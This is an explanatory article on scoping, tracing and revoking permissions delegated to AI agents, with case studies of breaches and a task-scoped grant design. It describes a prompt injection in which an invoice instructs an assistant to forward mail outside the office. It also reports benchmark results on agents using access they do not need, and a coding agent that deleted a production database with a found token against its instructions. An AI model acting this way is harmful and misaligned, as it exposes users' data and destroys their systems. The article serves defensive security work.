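# Revoking, delegating and combining permissions in AI agent systems

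## What delegated authority is and how it exceeds its purpose

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and take actions towards a goal. It needs permission to act on someone's email, files or accounts, and normally gets it from the person who wants the work done. Lending permission this way is called delegation, and computer security researchers studied it decades before language models existed. A persistent problem is that computer systems seldom record what a permission is for. A person lends access for one task, but the system records only a rule about accounts, files and operations. That rule can stay in force after the task is over, extend to other programs, or combine with other rules to allow something nobody agreed to.

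A *principal* is a person, program or agent that can hold permissions and be restricted to them. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), called it the "unit of accountability in a computer system". A *permission* is what the system lets a principal do directly. A *grant* is both the act of one principal giving another a permission, with its limits, and the record of that act.

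### Agents, tools and sub-agents

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes the typical agent as a loop. The agent takes instructions, uses them to fetch more context, processes the results, perhaps takes an action, and returns a response.

An agent acts through tools, which are functions outside the model, such as a mail search or a database query. The host program that runs the agent puts a description of each tool into the model's input. The model produces a structured request with a tool's name and arguments, and the host carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, where it can affect the next choice. Many hosts reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for finding and calling them. *Authorization Architectures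 for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories, all from the sixteen months to February 2026.

In this arrangement the model chooses the action, but the host usually holds the passwords and keys. Surapani and colleagues point out that the person who asked for the task, the component that picks the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request can be four separate parties. A mail server, for example, receives a valid credential and a message to send, but it can't determine from them why the message is being sent.

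Agents also start sub-agents, each of which takes over part of a job, works with its own instructions and working memory, and reports back. The *delegation chain* is the sequence of grants from the first principal to the agent that finally acts. The *sink* is the service that carries out the action, here the mail server.

### An accountant's request

Suppose an accountant asks an AI assistant on Wednesday to reconcile the March invoices by Friday. The assistant may read the one folder in the accountant's mailbox that holds the suppliers' invoices, write one spreadsheet and email one summary to the accountant's manager. It starts a sub-agent to extract the figures from the invoices. Any colleague would understand without further explanation that the task includes nothing more.

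The oldest way to give the assistant access to the mailbox is to hand over the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this: the outside program has to store the password, it gains far more access than it needs, and the owner cannot set a time limit. The owner also cannot shut out one program without changing the password, which shuts out all of them.

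OAuth, which Hardt's document defines, replaces the password with tokens. The assistant sends the accountant's browser to an authorization server that the mail provider trusts. The accountant signs in there, sees what access the assistant wants, and approves it. The server then issues an *access token*, a string that stands for a certain scope and duration of access, and the host attaches it to each call to the mail service. The server may also issue a *refresh token*, which the assistant can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. The assistant can therefore keep its access for months, even if each access token lasts only an hour. Such long-lived grants are easy to forget, and one of them, to an outside AI tool, played a part in the breach at the web-hosting company Vercel.

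MCP authorizes agents mainly through OAuth, according to Booth and colleagues. Google describes one OAuth scope for reading Gmail as "View your email messages and settings" and the one for sending as "Send email on your behalf". The accountant had one folder and one recipient in mind, but neither description mentions a folder, a recipient, a month of invoices or a Friday deadline. So the grant is wider than the request before the assistant has done anything.

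Besides OAuth, an agent can get authority through an API key, a long secret string that a service issues to an account. Any program that attaches the key to a request acts as that account. API keys and most OAuth access tokens are *bearer tokens*, credentials that work for whoever holds them. If several agents share a key, the service cannot tell them apart.

Companies that run agents on rented servers often use a cloud role instead. An administrator attaches a set of permissions to a machine or program, and the cloud provider supplies credentials to whatever runs there. Surapani and colleagues found that the versions from Amazon, Google and Microsoft restrict which kinds of tool or service an agent can reach. The service that the agent calls receives the agent's identity but not the scope that a particular human delegated. If ten accountants use one assistant under one role, every request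 carries the same permissions, whichever accountant it is for.

### Access lists, capabilities and ambient authority

Once a permission exists, the system needs somewhere to keep it. Security textbooks usually picture the choice as a table, with principals down the side and resources along the top. For the accountant's office, a small part of it might look like this:

| | March invoices | Reconciliation spreadsheet | Salary letters |
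| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accountant | read | read, write | read |
| Assistant | read | write | none |
| Manager | none | read | read |

Each column lists what each principal may do to one resource, and the system stores this *access-control list* with the resource. Each row lists what one principal may do, and a capability system stores that list with the principal. A *capability* is an unforgeable token that both names a resource and gives the right to use it.

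Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argued in *Capability Myths Demolished* that access-control lists and capabilities are not equivalent, although they look like two ways of storing the same table of permissions, because the table omits both the rules by which its entries change and how a program refers to a resource. Under access-control lists, a program supplies a name, and the system separately decides whether the caller may use the resource with that name. With a capability, the program cannot refer to the resource without also presenting the right to use it.

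*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) compares two Unix commands that copy a file, `cp foo.txt bar.txt` and `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`. The program `cp` receives the two file names as text, and since a user might type any name, it has to run with the user's access to every file. In the second command, the user's shell opens the two files and passes them to `cat` already open. `cat` needs no other access, but on an ordinary Unix machine it still runs with all the user's access.

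Nearly every other program does too, including Solitaire, which could read the user's email without breaking any rule of the system. Permission that applies to whatever a program asks for, because of who runs it, is called *ambient authority*. Miller and colleagues compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone who is allowed through. Visitors never choose a key, so they never indicate which permission they are using or for what purpose. An OAuth token looks more like a key, but when the host attaches the same token to every mail call, the effect on the agent is much the same, because the permission applies automatically whenever the model asks for a message.

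### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the best-known accident with ambient authority, which happened in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Any user could run the compiler and give it the name of a file to receive debugging output. The staff later made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file in SYSX called STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory.

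SYSX also held BILL, the company's billing records. A user learned that name and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. Because the compiler had its licence, the operating system allowed the request, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access there, and the name SYSX didn't exist when the compiler's code was written. It could refuse to write only to BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files and would hold more. The code was correct until the staff added the licence, and to notice the problem they would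 have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

The compiler was a deputy, a program that acts with permissions from more than one source. Some came from the user who ran it, and one came from Tymshare. It was confused because it could not specify which permission it was using for a particular write. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two sets of permissions, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy's solution was capabilities. The compiler would hold one for STAT, and the user would pass in another for the debugging file. A user with no right to BILL could not pass in a capability for it.

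A deputy can misuse its authority even when it uses capabilities. Miller and colleagues warn that a program that tries every capability it holds until one works has the same problem as the compiler. Capabilities alone also do not protect a language-model agent, because text from outsiders can influence which one the model uses.

The simplest AI version works the same way as the original. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to show all salaries. The employee is not permitted to access the salary database, but the agent is, because it does administrative work. If the agent answers, the employee has read the salaries through it. The requester can also be an agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission and asks another agent that has it. Language models tend to accept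 such requests because their training generally does not teach them to question whether a requester has the authority to ask.

Surapani and colleagues see three differences between these cases and the compiler. A model's decision depends on its prompt and is probabilistic, so the same request may succeed one day and fail another. The permissions come from a chain of people, companies and programs, while the compiler's came from two sources. And the harmful request can arrive inside a document or email that the agent reads as part of its work, instead of coming from a user. This attack is called prompt injection.

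### Permission and authority

In all these stories, someone brings about an effect without having permission for it. Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which covers what a program may do to the things it can reach directly, from *authority*, which covers every effect it can bring about, whether directly or through other programs. In their example, Alice may read a file and Bob may not. If Alice may also send messages to Bob, and sends him copies of the text, then Bob has authority to read the file, even though his permissions have not changed and nobody has broken a rule.

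A program's authority can extend far beyond its permissions. For example, permission to read a mailbox covers only the messages in it. But many online services let people reset a forgotten password through an emailed link, so a program that can read the mailbox and open web pages also has authority over accounts not listed in its grant.

Authority is also harder to establish. Anyone can look up a permission in a table, but Bob's authority depends on what Alice does. Miller and Shapiro note that an analyst who looks only at the arrangement of permissions can get a reliable "no" or a "maybe". Bob can never read the file if no path connects him to it, but he might if a path exists. Knowing how the programs along the path behave can turn some of the maybes into noes. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of permission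 and authority, including separate bounds for what a program can do now and what it may be able to do eventually. When a path runs through a language model, knowledge of behaviour is less useful than it was for Alice, because the model's behaviour depends on whatever text it has just read. It is therefore safer to keep treating those cases as "maybe".

### Three ways the accountant's grant goes wrong

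Two design principles from 1975 give a standard for judging the accountant's arrangement. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *least privilege*, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error.

*Complete mediation* means that the system checks authority on every access to every object. The rule also applies during start-up, recovery and shutdown, and it is a reason to doubt any design that reuses the result of an earlier check.

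The task ends when the accountant gets the summary on Friday afternoon, but the assistant still has access to the folder on Monday. Even if the access token has expired over the weekend, the assistant can use the refresh token to get a new one and read the April invoices as they come in. No component has malfunctioned. The grant has a scope and perhaps an end date, but neither is tied to the reconciliation, so finishing it changes nothing at the authorization server. Surapani and colleagues observe that a token can outlast a task or expire in the middle of it. Programs can also outlast the work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses the term "orphaned instances" for agents that keep running after someone has shut down the agent supervising them.

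The sub-agent already has too much access on Wednesday, when it needs only the text of some invoices but receives the whole mailbox. The consent screen expanded access from one folder to all the accountant's mail, and the assistant then passed on its mail tool without restricting it. This second step can happen without anyone deciding on it. Anthropic states in the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code that sub-agents by default inherit the main conversation's built-in tools and MCP tools, except for some that the software removes. A sub-agent running in the background keeps every MCP tool. A developer can give a sub-agent a shorter list of tools, but has to think to do so. If the inherited tools include a mail connection, a sub-agent that extracts figures could also open the salary letters. It may also know less than the assistant about what the accountant wanted, because a sub-agent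 often gets only a partial description of the task.

The assistant can still combine reading and emailing. It has to read invoices and send one email, so least privilege gives no reason to withhold either permission. Suppose a supplier's invoice contains an instruction to forward everything in the folder to an outside address. The model receives this line in the same input as the accountant's instructions and may act on it. If it does, the host calls the mail tool with a valid token, and the invoices go to the outside address. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case, in which an agent that is supposed to summarize invoices passes a payment request from one of the messages to a finance sub-agent. Each step in their example uses an ordinary feature of such systems.

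The invoices can leak even under complete mediation. The mail service checks both the read and the send, and both are permitted. Comparing the agent's permissions with the user's is enough to catch the employee who asked for salaries, but it does not help here, because the accountant may read all of those invoices and write to anyone. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the assistant has become Alice, and the outsider has gained authority to read the mailbox without having any permission on it.

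This kind of leak can also happen without an outsider or an attack. The sub-agent can read the whole mailbox, and the assistant writes the summary from whatever the sub-agent returns, so the manager may receive a figure from a confidential message that the accountant would never have forwarded. One of the questions Booth and colleagues put to industry is how to determine, when an agent aggregates data from several sources, how sensitive the result is and whether the person receiving it is authorized to see it.

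## Tracing the permissions already in force

Someone has to find a grant before they can narrow or withdraw it, and the issuer is the place to look. The issuer is the system that created the credential and later accepts or rejects it. The accountant's office might deal with four kinds of issuer: the identity provider that handles sign-in (here Google), a cloud account, a code host such as GitHub, and the tool servers that its agents call. An agent's own settings are a poorer source because they show only the connections it uses now, while an issuer may still accept grants that everyone has forgotten.

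Each entry in the inventory needs the person who gave the grant, the program that holds it, its scope, its purpose, its expiry and its owner, meaning whoever has to answer for it today. It also needs any other secrets that the holder could read by using the grant, because one credential often leads to the next. The giver's name becomes important again when someone withdraws a grant and has to find the later ones that depended on it. For the accountant's assistant, the entry might look like this:

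| Item | Entry | Where to find it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Giver | the accountant | Google's list of tokens |
| Holder | the assistant, under its OAuth client ID | Google's list of tokens |
| Scope | read all mail, send mail, edit all spreadsheets | Google's list of tokens |
| Date | Wednesday | Google's log |
| Purpose | reconcile the March invoices | ask the accountant |
| Expiry | Friday, after the summary goes out | ask the accountant |
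| Owner | the accountant | ask the manager |
| Secrets exposed | an API key in an old message | search the mailbox |

### The identity provider

An administrator of Google Workspace, the company version of Gmail and Google's office programs, can view and download a list of every third-party app that has accessed the company's data. The list shows how many people use each app and which scopes it requests. Google warns that details typically take 24 to 48 hours to appear. By default, an employee can connect any third-party app, and the app can request any of that employee's Google data, so the list may include apps that no administrator approved.

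The administrator has to query one user at a time to see individual grants. Each record, as defined in Google's *REST Resource*, has fields for the user, the app and the scopes, but none for a date, purpose, expiry or owner. The app's client ID identifies the whole app, so an assistant and all its sub-agents appear as a single holder.

The date of a grant is in a separate log. According to Google's *OAuth log events*, an administrator can look up who authorized which app, when, and with which scopes. Some of the more expensive editions also log the calls that apps make with their tokens, which helps to tell a grant in use from an abandoned one. But Google's *Reports API* limits each report to the last 180 days, so a company that starts its inventory in December can't recover the date of a grant from May unless it saved the log earlier.

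The scope names still need translating into actions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) uses a table from Google that lists the scopes authorizing each method of 517 programming interfaces. Any one of the scopes listed for a method is enough to call it, so finding out what a scope allows means collecting every method that lists it. Labelling scopes high or low risk is less work, but the labels can mislead. For example, the paper describes two permissions that Microsoft rates at the same level. Each is just sufficient for the same job, but they otherwise allow different things.

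### Cloud accounts and code hosts

Two benchmarks that test how well AI agents answer security questions also make good checklists for reviewing a cloud account. *Sola-Visibility-ISPM* (2026) includes questions about who owns each secret in AWS, Amazon's cloud, which active keys are more than 90 days old, and which roles trust accounts outside the company. *Cross-Vendor Sola ISPM Benchmark* (2026) combines records from several systems, and one of its questions asks which AWS credentials have an owner who does not match any active employee in the personnel system. Such credentials still work, even though no current employee can explain what they are for.

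A single listing can also miss permissions that an account holds only some of the time. Parisel (2026), in *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, took about 100 snapshots of one large organization's Microsoft cloud over roughly a year. About 11,000 program accounts held permissions at the start, and about 20,000 more appeared or became active again later. In one group of some 1,200 accounts, 132 moved repeatedly through a cycle of different permission sets, in which at least one change had no direct way back. Parisel argues that an auditor should rate such an account by the most powerful set in its cycle, even if it has only read access today. That goes a little far, since the account doesn't currently hold those stronger permissions, but the cycling is a good reason to keep dated copies of the inventory.

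On a code host, a search for permissions already in force has to cover files as well as accounts. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) found 1,748 working API keys for 14 popular services exposed on public web pages, where they had stayed for an average of 12 months.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) describes how LiteLLM, which makes software for routing calls to language models, lost control of a release through one such key. On May 27, 2026, someone at the company put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained an administrator's key to an internal platform for AI agents. The company deleted the file about three hours later, but it remained visible in the repository's history. The team noted that the key needed revoking, but nobody revoked it.

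On October 10 an intruder used the key to take over the platform. The platform's agents only needed to propose code changes on GitHub, but their token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organization and had no scope limits. The intruder used that token to run build jobs that copied out more secrets, including two engineers' tokens. On October 21 the intruder triggered a malicious release with one stolen token and approved it with another. An inventory entry for the platform's key would have listed two serious problems, a revocation that was months overdue and an organization owner's token among the exposed secrets.

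### Tool servers

Many tool servers have no grants to list because their callers need no credential. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an internet search that confirmed 7,973 live servers that agents can reach through MCP. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without authentication, 29% accepted a fixed token or API key, and the rest used OAuth. Most of the open servers in a random sample were tests or demonstrations, but one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records. For an open server, the inventory has to record the server itself and the accounts it can use.

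Connecting an assistant to a server that uses OAuth can involve two grants. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of these servers in full, and 81 also connected to an outside service through delegated authorization. If the accountant connects an assistant to such a server, one grant lets the assistant call the server and another lets the server act at, say, GitHub. Different parties issue the two grants, and removing the first does not remove the second. The server also stores other people's credentials. David (2026) reports in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* that an attacker read customers' session tokens from an MCP server run by the German web host Mittwald and broke into 56 customer projects.

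Skills, the packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular kind of work, also need checking. *SkillScope* (2026) confirmed excessive privileges in 6,590 of 68,312 skills. The list of servers also goes out of date quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed 464 servers, but 193 of them were missing when it repeated a scan three days later.

### The Vercel breach

The April 2026 breach at the web host Vercel began with permissions an employee had granted to another company's AI tool. Context.ai had launched the tool, an office suite with AI agents, in June 2025. The agents could build documents and presentations and act in a user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions.

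Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, so Context.ai would not have been on a list of Vercel's suppliers, but it would have been on Google's list of accessed apps. Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026) adds that Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant such broad access across the company's Google Workspace. An administrator could have stopped the chain here by requiring approval for new apps.

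In March 2026 Context.ai discovered an intruder in its AWS environment. It brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, told one customer it had identified as affected, and closed the environment, which ended the consumer product. It realized only in April, partly from information Vercel provided, that the intruder had probably taken its users' OAuth tokens. Context.ai says the tokens were taken before the closure, though some secondary accounts describe the product as already retired when the intruder got in.

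Context.ai does not say that it revoked those tokens when it closed the environment. Closing the environment could not have revoked them, because Google had issued them for Google accounts and would keep accepting them. With a list of every token in the environment, Context.ai could have revoked them all in March without first proving that anyone had stolen them. Vercel could also have ended the app's access, because Google lets an administrator delete all the tokens that a user has issued to a particular app. An expiry date in Vercel's inventory would have given it a reason to delete them even without news of the intrusion.

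Revocation in March might still have come too late to keep the intruder out completely. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) dates the first use of the token to March and the intruder's movements inside Vercel to March and April. Trend Micro corrected its timeline once, so the exact order of events is uncertain.

According to Vercel (2026), the intruder used the access from Context.ai to take over the employee's Google account, then used that account to reach the employee's Vercel account. Vercel has not explained how the intruder got from one account to the other. Possibilities suggested by Trend Micro include shared sign-in, a password found in the employee's mail or documents, and another connected tool. An inventory of what the Google account could open, including the Vercel account, would at least have shown the connection. If the intruder used shared sign-in, a separate second factor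 at Vercel might have blocked the attempt.

The intruder used the employee's account to get into an internal Vercel environment and then read customers' environment variables. These are settings that a hosting platform passes to a program when it runs, and developers often put database passwords and API keys in them. Customers could mark a variable as sensitive so that nobody could read its value back, but Trend Micro notes that they had to do this for each variable. The intruder decrypted the values of unmarked variables. Customers could have protected those secrets by marking them, and Vercel could have limited the damage by tracing which staff accounts could be used to reach systems that could decrypt them.

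Vercel warned its customers that deleting a project, or even a whole account, would not make them safe. Deletion removes Vercel's copy of a database password, but the database still accepts the password. Customers had to replace their secrets before deleting anything, because deletion could also remove the list of what needed replacing.

Vercel also published the client ID of Context.ai's Google app so administrators elsewhere could search their own lists for it. Vercel believed the theft might affect hundreds of the app's users across many organizations.

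Attackers still target hosting platforms. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) discloses that in October 2026 an intruder at Railway, another hosting company, obtained and decrypted customers' variables from up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

The theft from the sales-software company Salesloft in August 2025 involved many grants. Customers had connected Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent, to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept sales and support records. According to MWE's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, Salesloft confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens for these connections.

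*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the theft, reports that the thief used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of Salesforce data from August 8 to at least August 18. The thief then searched the data for AWS keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

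On August 20 Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. This shut the thief out of the Salesforce accounts, but a password in an exported support ticket would still work at the service it belonged to. Larsen and colleagues therefore told customers to search their records for secrets and replace any they found. On August 28 they widened the warning to every token connected to Drift, after finding that the thief had also opened a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes.

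Drift's customers had made the dangerous grant themselves, so they could have found it in their own inventories. Vercel's customers had no entry for Context.ai in theirs, which could have shown at most that Vercel held their secrets.

### What one stolen token reaches

Jared Atkinson argues in SpecterOps' *The Vercel Breach Explains Why Identity Attack Path Management Can’t Wait* (2026) that reviews should cover the whole attack path, meaning every step from one credential to something valuable. Much of the commentary on Vercel blamed the employee's "Allow All" grant, which Atkinson considers correct but too narrow. Atkinson relies on the Clean Source Principle, which holds that a resource is only as secure as everything that controls it. Once the employee had granted access, the security of Vercel's Google Workspace depended partly on Context.ai's servers and its staff's laptops. A review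 of scopes alone would not reveal where that dependence led. SpecterOps sells software for mapping such paths, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

The accountant's office is small enough to map by hand. Suppose a thief steals the assistant's refresh token. An old message in the mailbox contains an API key for the bookkeeping service, which stores a key to the payroll files. The supplier portal resets passwords by email without requiring a second factor.

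```
stolen token
 |-- all mail
 |    |-- API key in old message --> bookkeeping service
 |    |                               |-- stored key --> payroll files
 |    |-- password-reset email ----> supplier portal
 |-- sending mail as the accountant
 |-- all spreadsheets
```

The token gives direct access to the mail, the sending service and the spreadsheets. It gives indirect access to three more things through other secrets. In the terms of the previous section, the first three are permissions, and all six are part of the thief's authority.

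Taipale and Lainio (2026), in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*, turn this kind of count into a measure. Each service v gets a weight w(v) for how much harm its loss would do, and the blast radius of a credential x is the sum of w(v) over every service reachable from x. Their model arranges credentials in a tree, where each service has exactly one parent. Passwords left in mailboxes are less orderly, so a search of a real office has to follow every route and count each service once. If the payroll files have a weight of 10 and everything else has a weight of 1, the stolen token scores 15. The same sum shows how much each possible repair would help:

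| Change | Services reached | Blast radius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 | 15 |
| Remove access to spreadsheets | 5 | 14 |
| Require a second factor at the supplier portal | 5 | 14 |
| Replace the API key in the old message | 4 | 4 |
| Limit mail reading to the invoice folder | 3 | 3 |

The payroll files would not appear in a review of the token's scopes. Replacing one old key protects them, although that key isn't part of the assistant's grant. This supports Atkinson's case for following paths. But the best repair in the table is a narrower scope, because a thief who can read only the invoice folder can't see the old message or the reset email.

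Taipale and Lainio also multiply each credential's blast radius by the chance that someone compromises it, and add up the results. The total is lower for designs in which the credentials most likely to leak give access to very little. The model doesn't estimate those chances, and the accountant's office could only guess at the chance of a break-in at an AI company.

The map also needs a rule for where a path ends. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines blast radius as what a mistake or compromise can reach before needing a new authorization decision. By that definition, the path to the supplier portal would end at a second factor on the accountant's phone. An instruction in the assistant's prompt to leave the portal alone would not end the path, because the thief can use the token without the assistant.

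## Writing a permission that fits one task

Limiting the assistant's mail access to one folder would protect the accountant's office better than any other single fix. To set that limit, someone has to turn the accountant's request into conditions that software can check. A mail server can check which folder holds a message, who will receive an email and how many emails the assistant has already sent, but it cannot determine whether reading a message helps to reconcile invoices.

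### The accountant's grant in full

The accountant gives the grant to one run of the assistant, for the purpose of reconciling the March invoices. It contains three permissions:

| | Read invoices | Write results | Send summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resource | supplier-invoice folder | reconciliation spreadsheet | accountant's mail account |
| Operation | read | write | send |
| Argument limits | messages received in March | cell values, not sharing settings | plain text, no attachments |
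| Recipient | none | none | the manager |
| Budget | 200 messages | 500 cells | one email |
| Expiry | when the summary goes out, Friday 6 pm at the latest | same | same |
| May pass it on | yes, to one sub-agent | no | no |

The request supplies the folder, the spreadsheet, the recipient and the deadline. Whoever writes the grant has to guess the rest, for example that 200 messages will be enough for a month. The purpose stays in the grant for later reviewers, but no server checks it.

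Limits based on guesses can block legitimate work. If the accountant asks for the reconciliation in early April and a supplier doesn't send its March invoice until Thursday, the date limit excludes that invoice. Someone then has to extend the grant, or the reconciliation will be incomplete.

The expiry has two parts because another system can't act on the end of the task until the mail service reports it, while the Friday deadline works without a report.

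### What OAuth can express

An ordinary OAuth scope is a short label, like Gmail's scope for sending mail, with no place for a recipient or a count. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, the standard also known as RFC 9396, give a transfer of 45 euros to one merchant as an example of what scopes cannot describe. The standard adds a parameter called `authorization_details`, which holds a list of structured objects. The authorization server uses them to ask for consent, and enforces the result together with the service. An object for the accountant's summary could look like this:

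```
{
  "type": "send_mail",
  "actions": ["send"],
  "identifier": "accountant-mailbox",
  "recipient": "manager@office.example",
  "attachments": false,
  "max_messages": 1
}
```

The standard defines the fields `type`, `actions` and `identifier`, along with others for locations, kinds of data and levels of privilege. The mail provider would have to define the last three fields in the example, and the permitted values of all of them.

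A single object permits every combination of the values it lists. If one object listed the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "invoices" and "results", it would permit changing the invoices. The accountant's grant therefore needs a separate object for each column of the table.

The standard has no general way to tell whether one request asks for more than another, because "write" may include "read" at one service and not at the next. It also defines no metadata to describe the types, so programs have to rely on separate agreements about what each type contains. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes an extension that would let programs look up these descriptions. The standard gives the accountant's office a format, but the limits take effect only if the mail provider implements them. Otherwise, the office has to put its own checking program between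 the assistant and the mail service, and keep the broad token where the assistant cannot read it.

### Earlier work on tasks and purposes

Roshan Thomas and Ravi Sandhu proposed task-based authorization in 1997 for office work that passes through a series of steps. In a conventional access table, each permission combines a subject, an object and an action, so the set of permissions P is a subset of S × O × A. Thomas and Sandhu added a usage count U and an authorization step AS, which gives P ⊆ S × O × A × U × AS. A permission takes effect when the work reaches its step and expires after the set number of uses. The one-email budget in the accountant's grant works the same way. Their approach suits work whose steps are known in advance, but an agent often discovers what it needs along the way.

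Purpose-based access control grew out of privacy protection. Rakesh Agrawal and colleagues proposed in 2002 that a database should store the purpose for which it holds each piece of personal data, and delete the data once that purpose no longer requires it. Ji-Won Byun and Ninghui Li later designed a scheme in which data is labeled with its intended purposes, each request states a purpose, and the database compares the two. A user's role helps determine which purposes that user may claim. Checking the role is less useful with an agent, because the assistant has the same role whether it is following the accountant's request or an instruction hidden in an invoice.

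### Agents with wider permissions than they need

Detailed grants would matter less if agents kept to their tasks anyway. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do by running 13 language models on a benchmark of 648 simulated tasks in seven fields, including finance and cloud administration. Each task had a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut outside the agent's authorization. No attacker was involved. In one example, an agent has to draft a follow-up email from a contact record it already has, but it can also search private customer records and a manager's mailbox for extra detail. The benchmark counts a run as drift if the agent makes any call on a prepared list of violations.

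| Model | Completed the task | Drifted | Completed without drifting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

Models that completed more tasks generally drifted more, most often by collecting data they did not need. For 86% of the tasks, at least one run by one of eight models finished without drifting, so drift was rarely necessary. An agent design that separates planning from execution cut Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's drift from 61% to 8%, but the share of runs within bounds that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%.

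These rates do not show how often agents drift in ordinary use. Cao and colleagues automatically accepted a task only if two trial models drifted in at least two of eight runs, and one of those models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then had the highest rate in the results. A person who checked 20 of the tasks found a workable permitted route in only 70% of them. The 13 models tested do not include the strongest ones of late 2026. The benchmark does show that capable models will often use access they do not need, even without an attacker.

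On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, founder Jer Crane writes that the agent was working in a test environment when it encountered a credential mismatch, and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. It looked for a token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested.

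*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, does not name the customer but includes the same deletion command. It confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that the token covered everything in the account. Railway later recovered the data, and it now waits 48 hours before carrying out any deletion made through its API, so that customers can undo it.

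Crane complains that Railway offered no way to narrow such a token. Abdelwahab replies that tokens for a single workspace or project existed, but admits that the token creation steps did not make clear which to choose, and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required. As Abdelwahab describes them, these tokens differ in how much of an account they cover, not in which operations they allow. A project token made for domain changes might therefore have been able to delete that project's data. A grant with an operation field could have allowed only domain changes.

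### Standing, per-task and per-action permission

PocketOS had a standing permission, which takes almost no effort to set up and never interrupts anyone. The owner can instead write a permission for each task or approve each action as it comes up.

| | Cost | Interruption | Damage when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standing permission | one decision | none | anything the credential reaches, until someone withdraws it |
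| Permission per task | one template per kind of task, or one model-written policy per request | at the start, and when something is missing | whatever the grant allows, until the task ends |
| Approval per action | little setup, but constant attention | every action | one action per mistaken approval |

Mistakes become more likely as approval prompts pile up, even though approval per action looks safest in the last column. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the internet company Cloudflare, compares the problem to User Account Control in Windows, which asked for confirmation so often that people stopped reading the prompts. Bucci, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, writes that people may grant broad authority just to stop the interruptions. An approval can also become outdated before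 the agent acts on it.

Silverlock prefers to grant permissions per task. A person writes a template once for each kind of job, such as a nightly reconciliation that may read certain tables and post to one channel. For each run, the system removes from the template any permissions that the person starting the task lacks, and issues a credential that expires with the task, after ten minutes in the example. People approve new templates, changes to templates, and a few high-risk actions that the template already allows.

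A task-specific permission suits the accountant, who reconciles invoices every month and could reuse a template with a new date range. The accountant could also keep one approval step, for the email to the manager, without getting tired of it. A standing permission makes more sense for a task like reading a public price list, where a mistake would do little harm.

### Who writes the policy

Someone has to know the job in advance to write a template for it. Fixed company rules, such as a ban on sending payroll data outside the office, apply to every job but do not describe any particular one. For unfamiliar requests, several research systems have a language model write the policy and ordinary code check each action against that policy.

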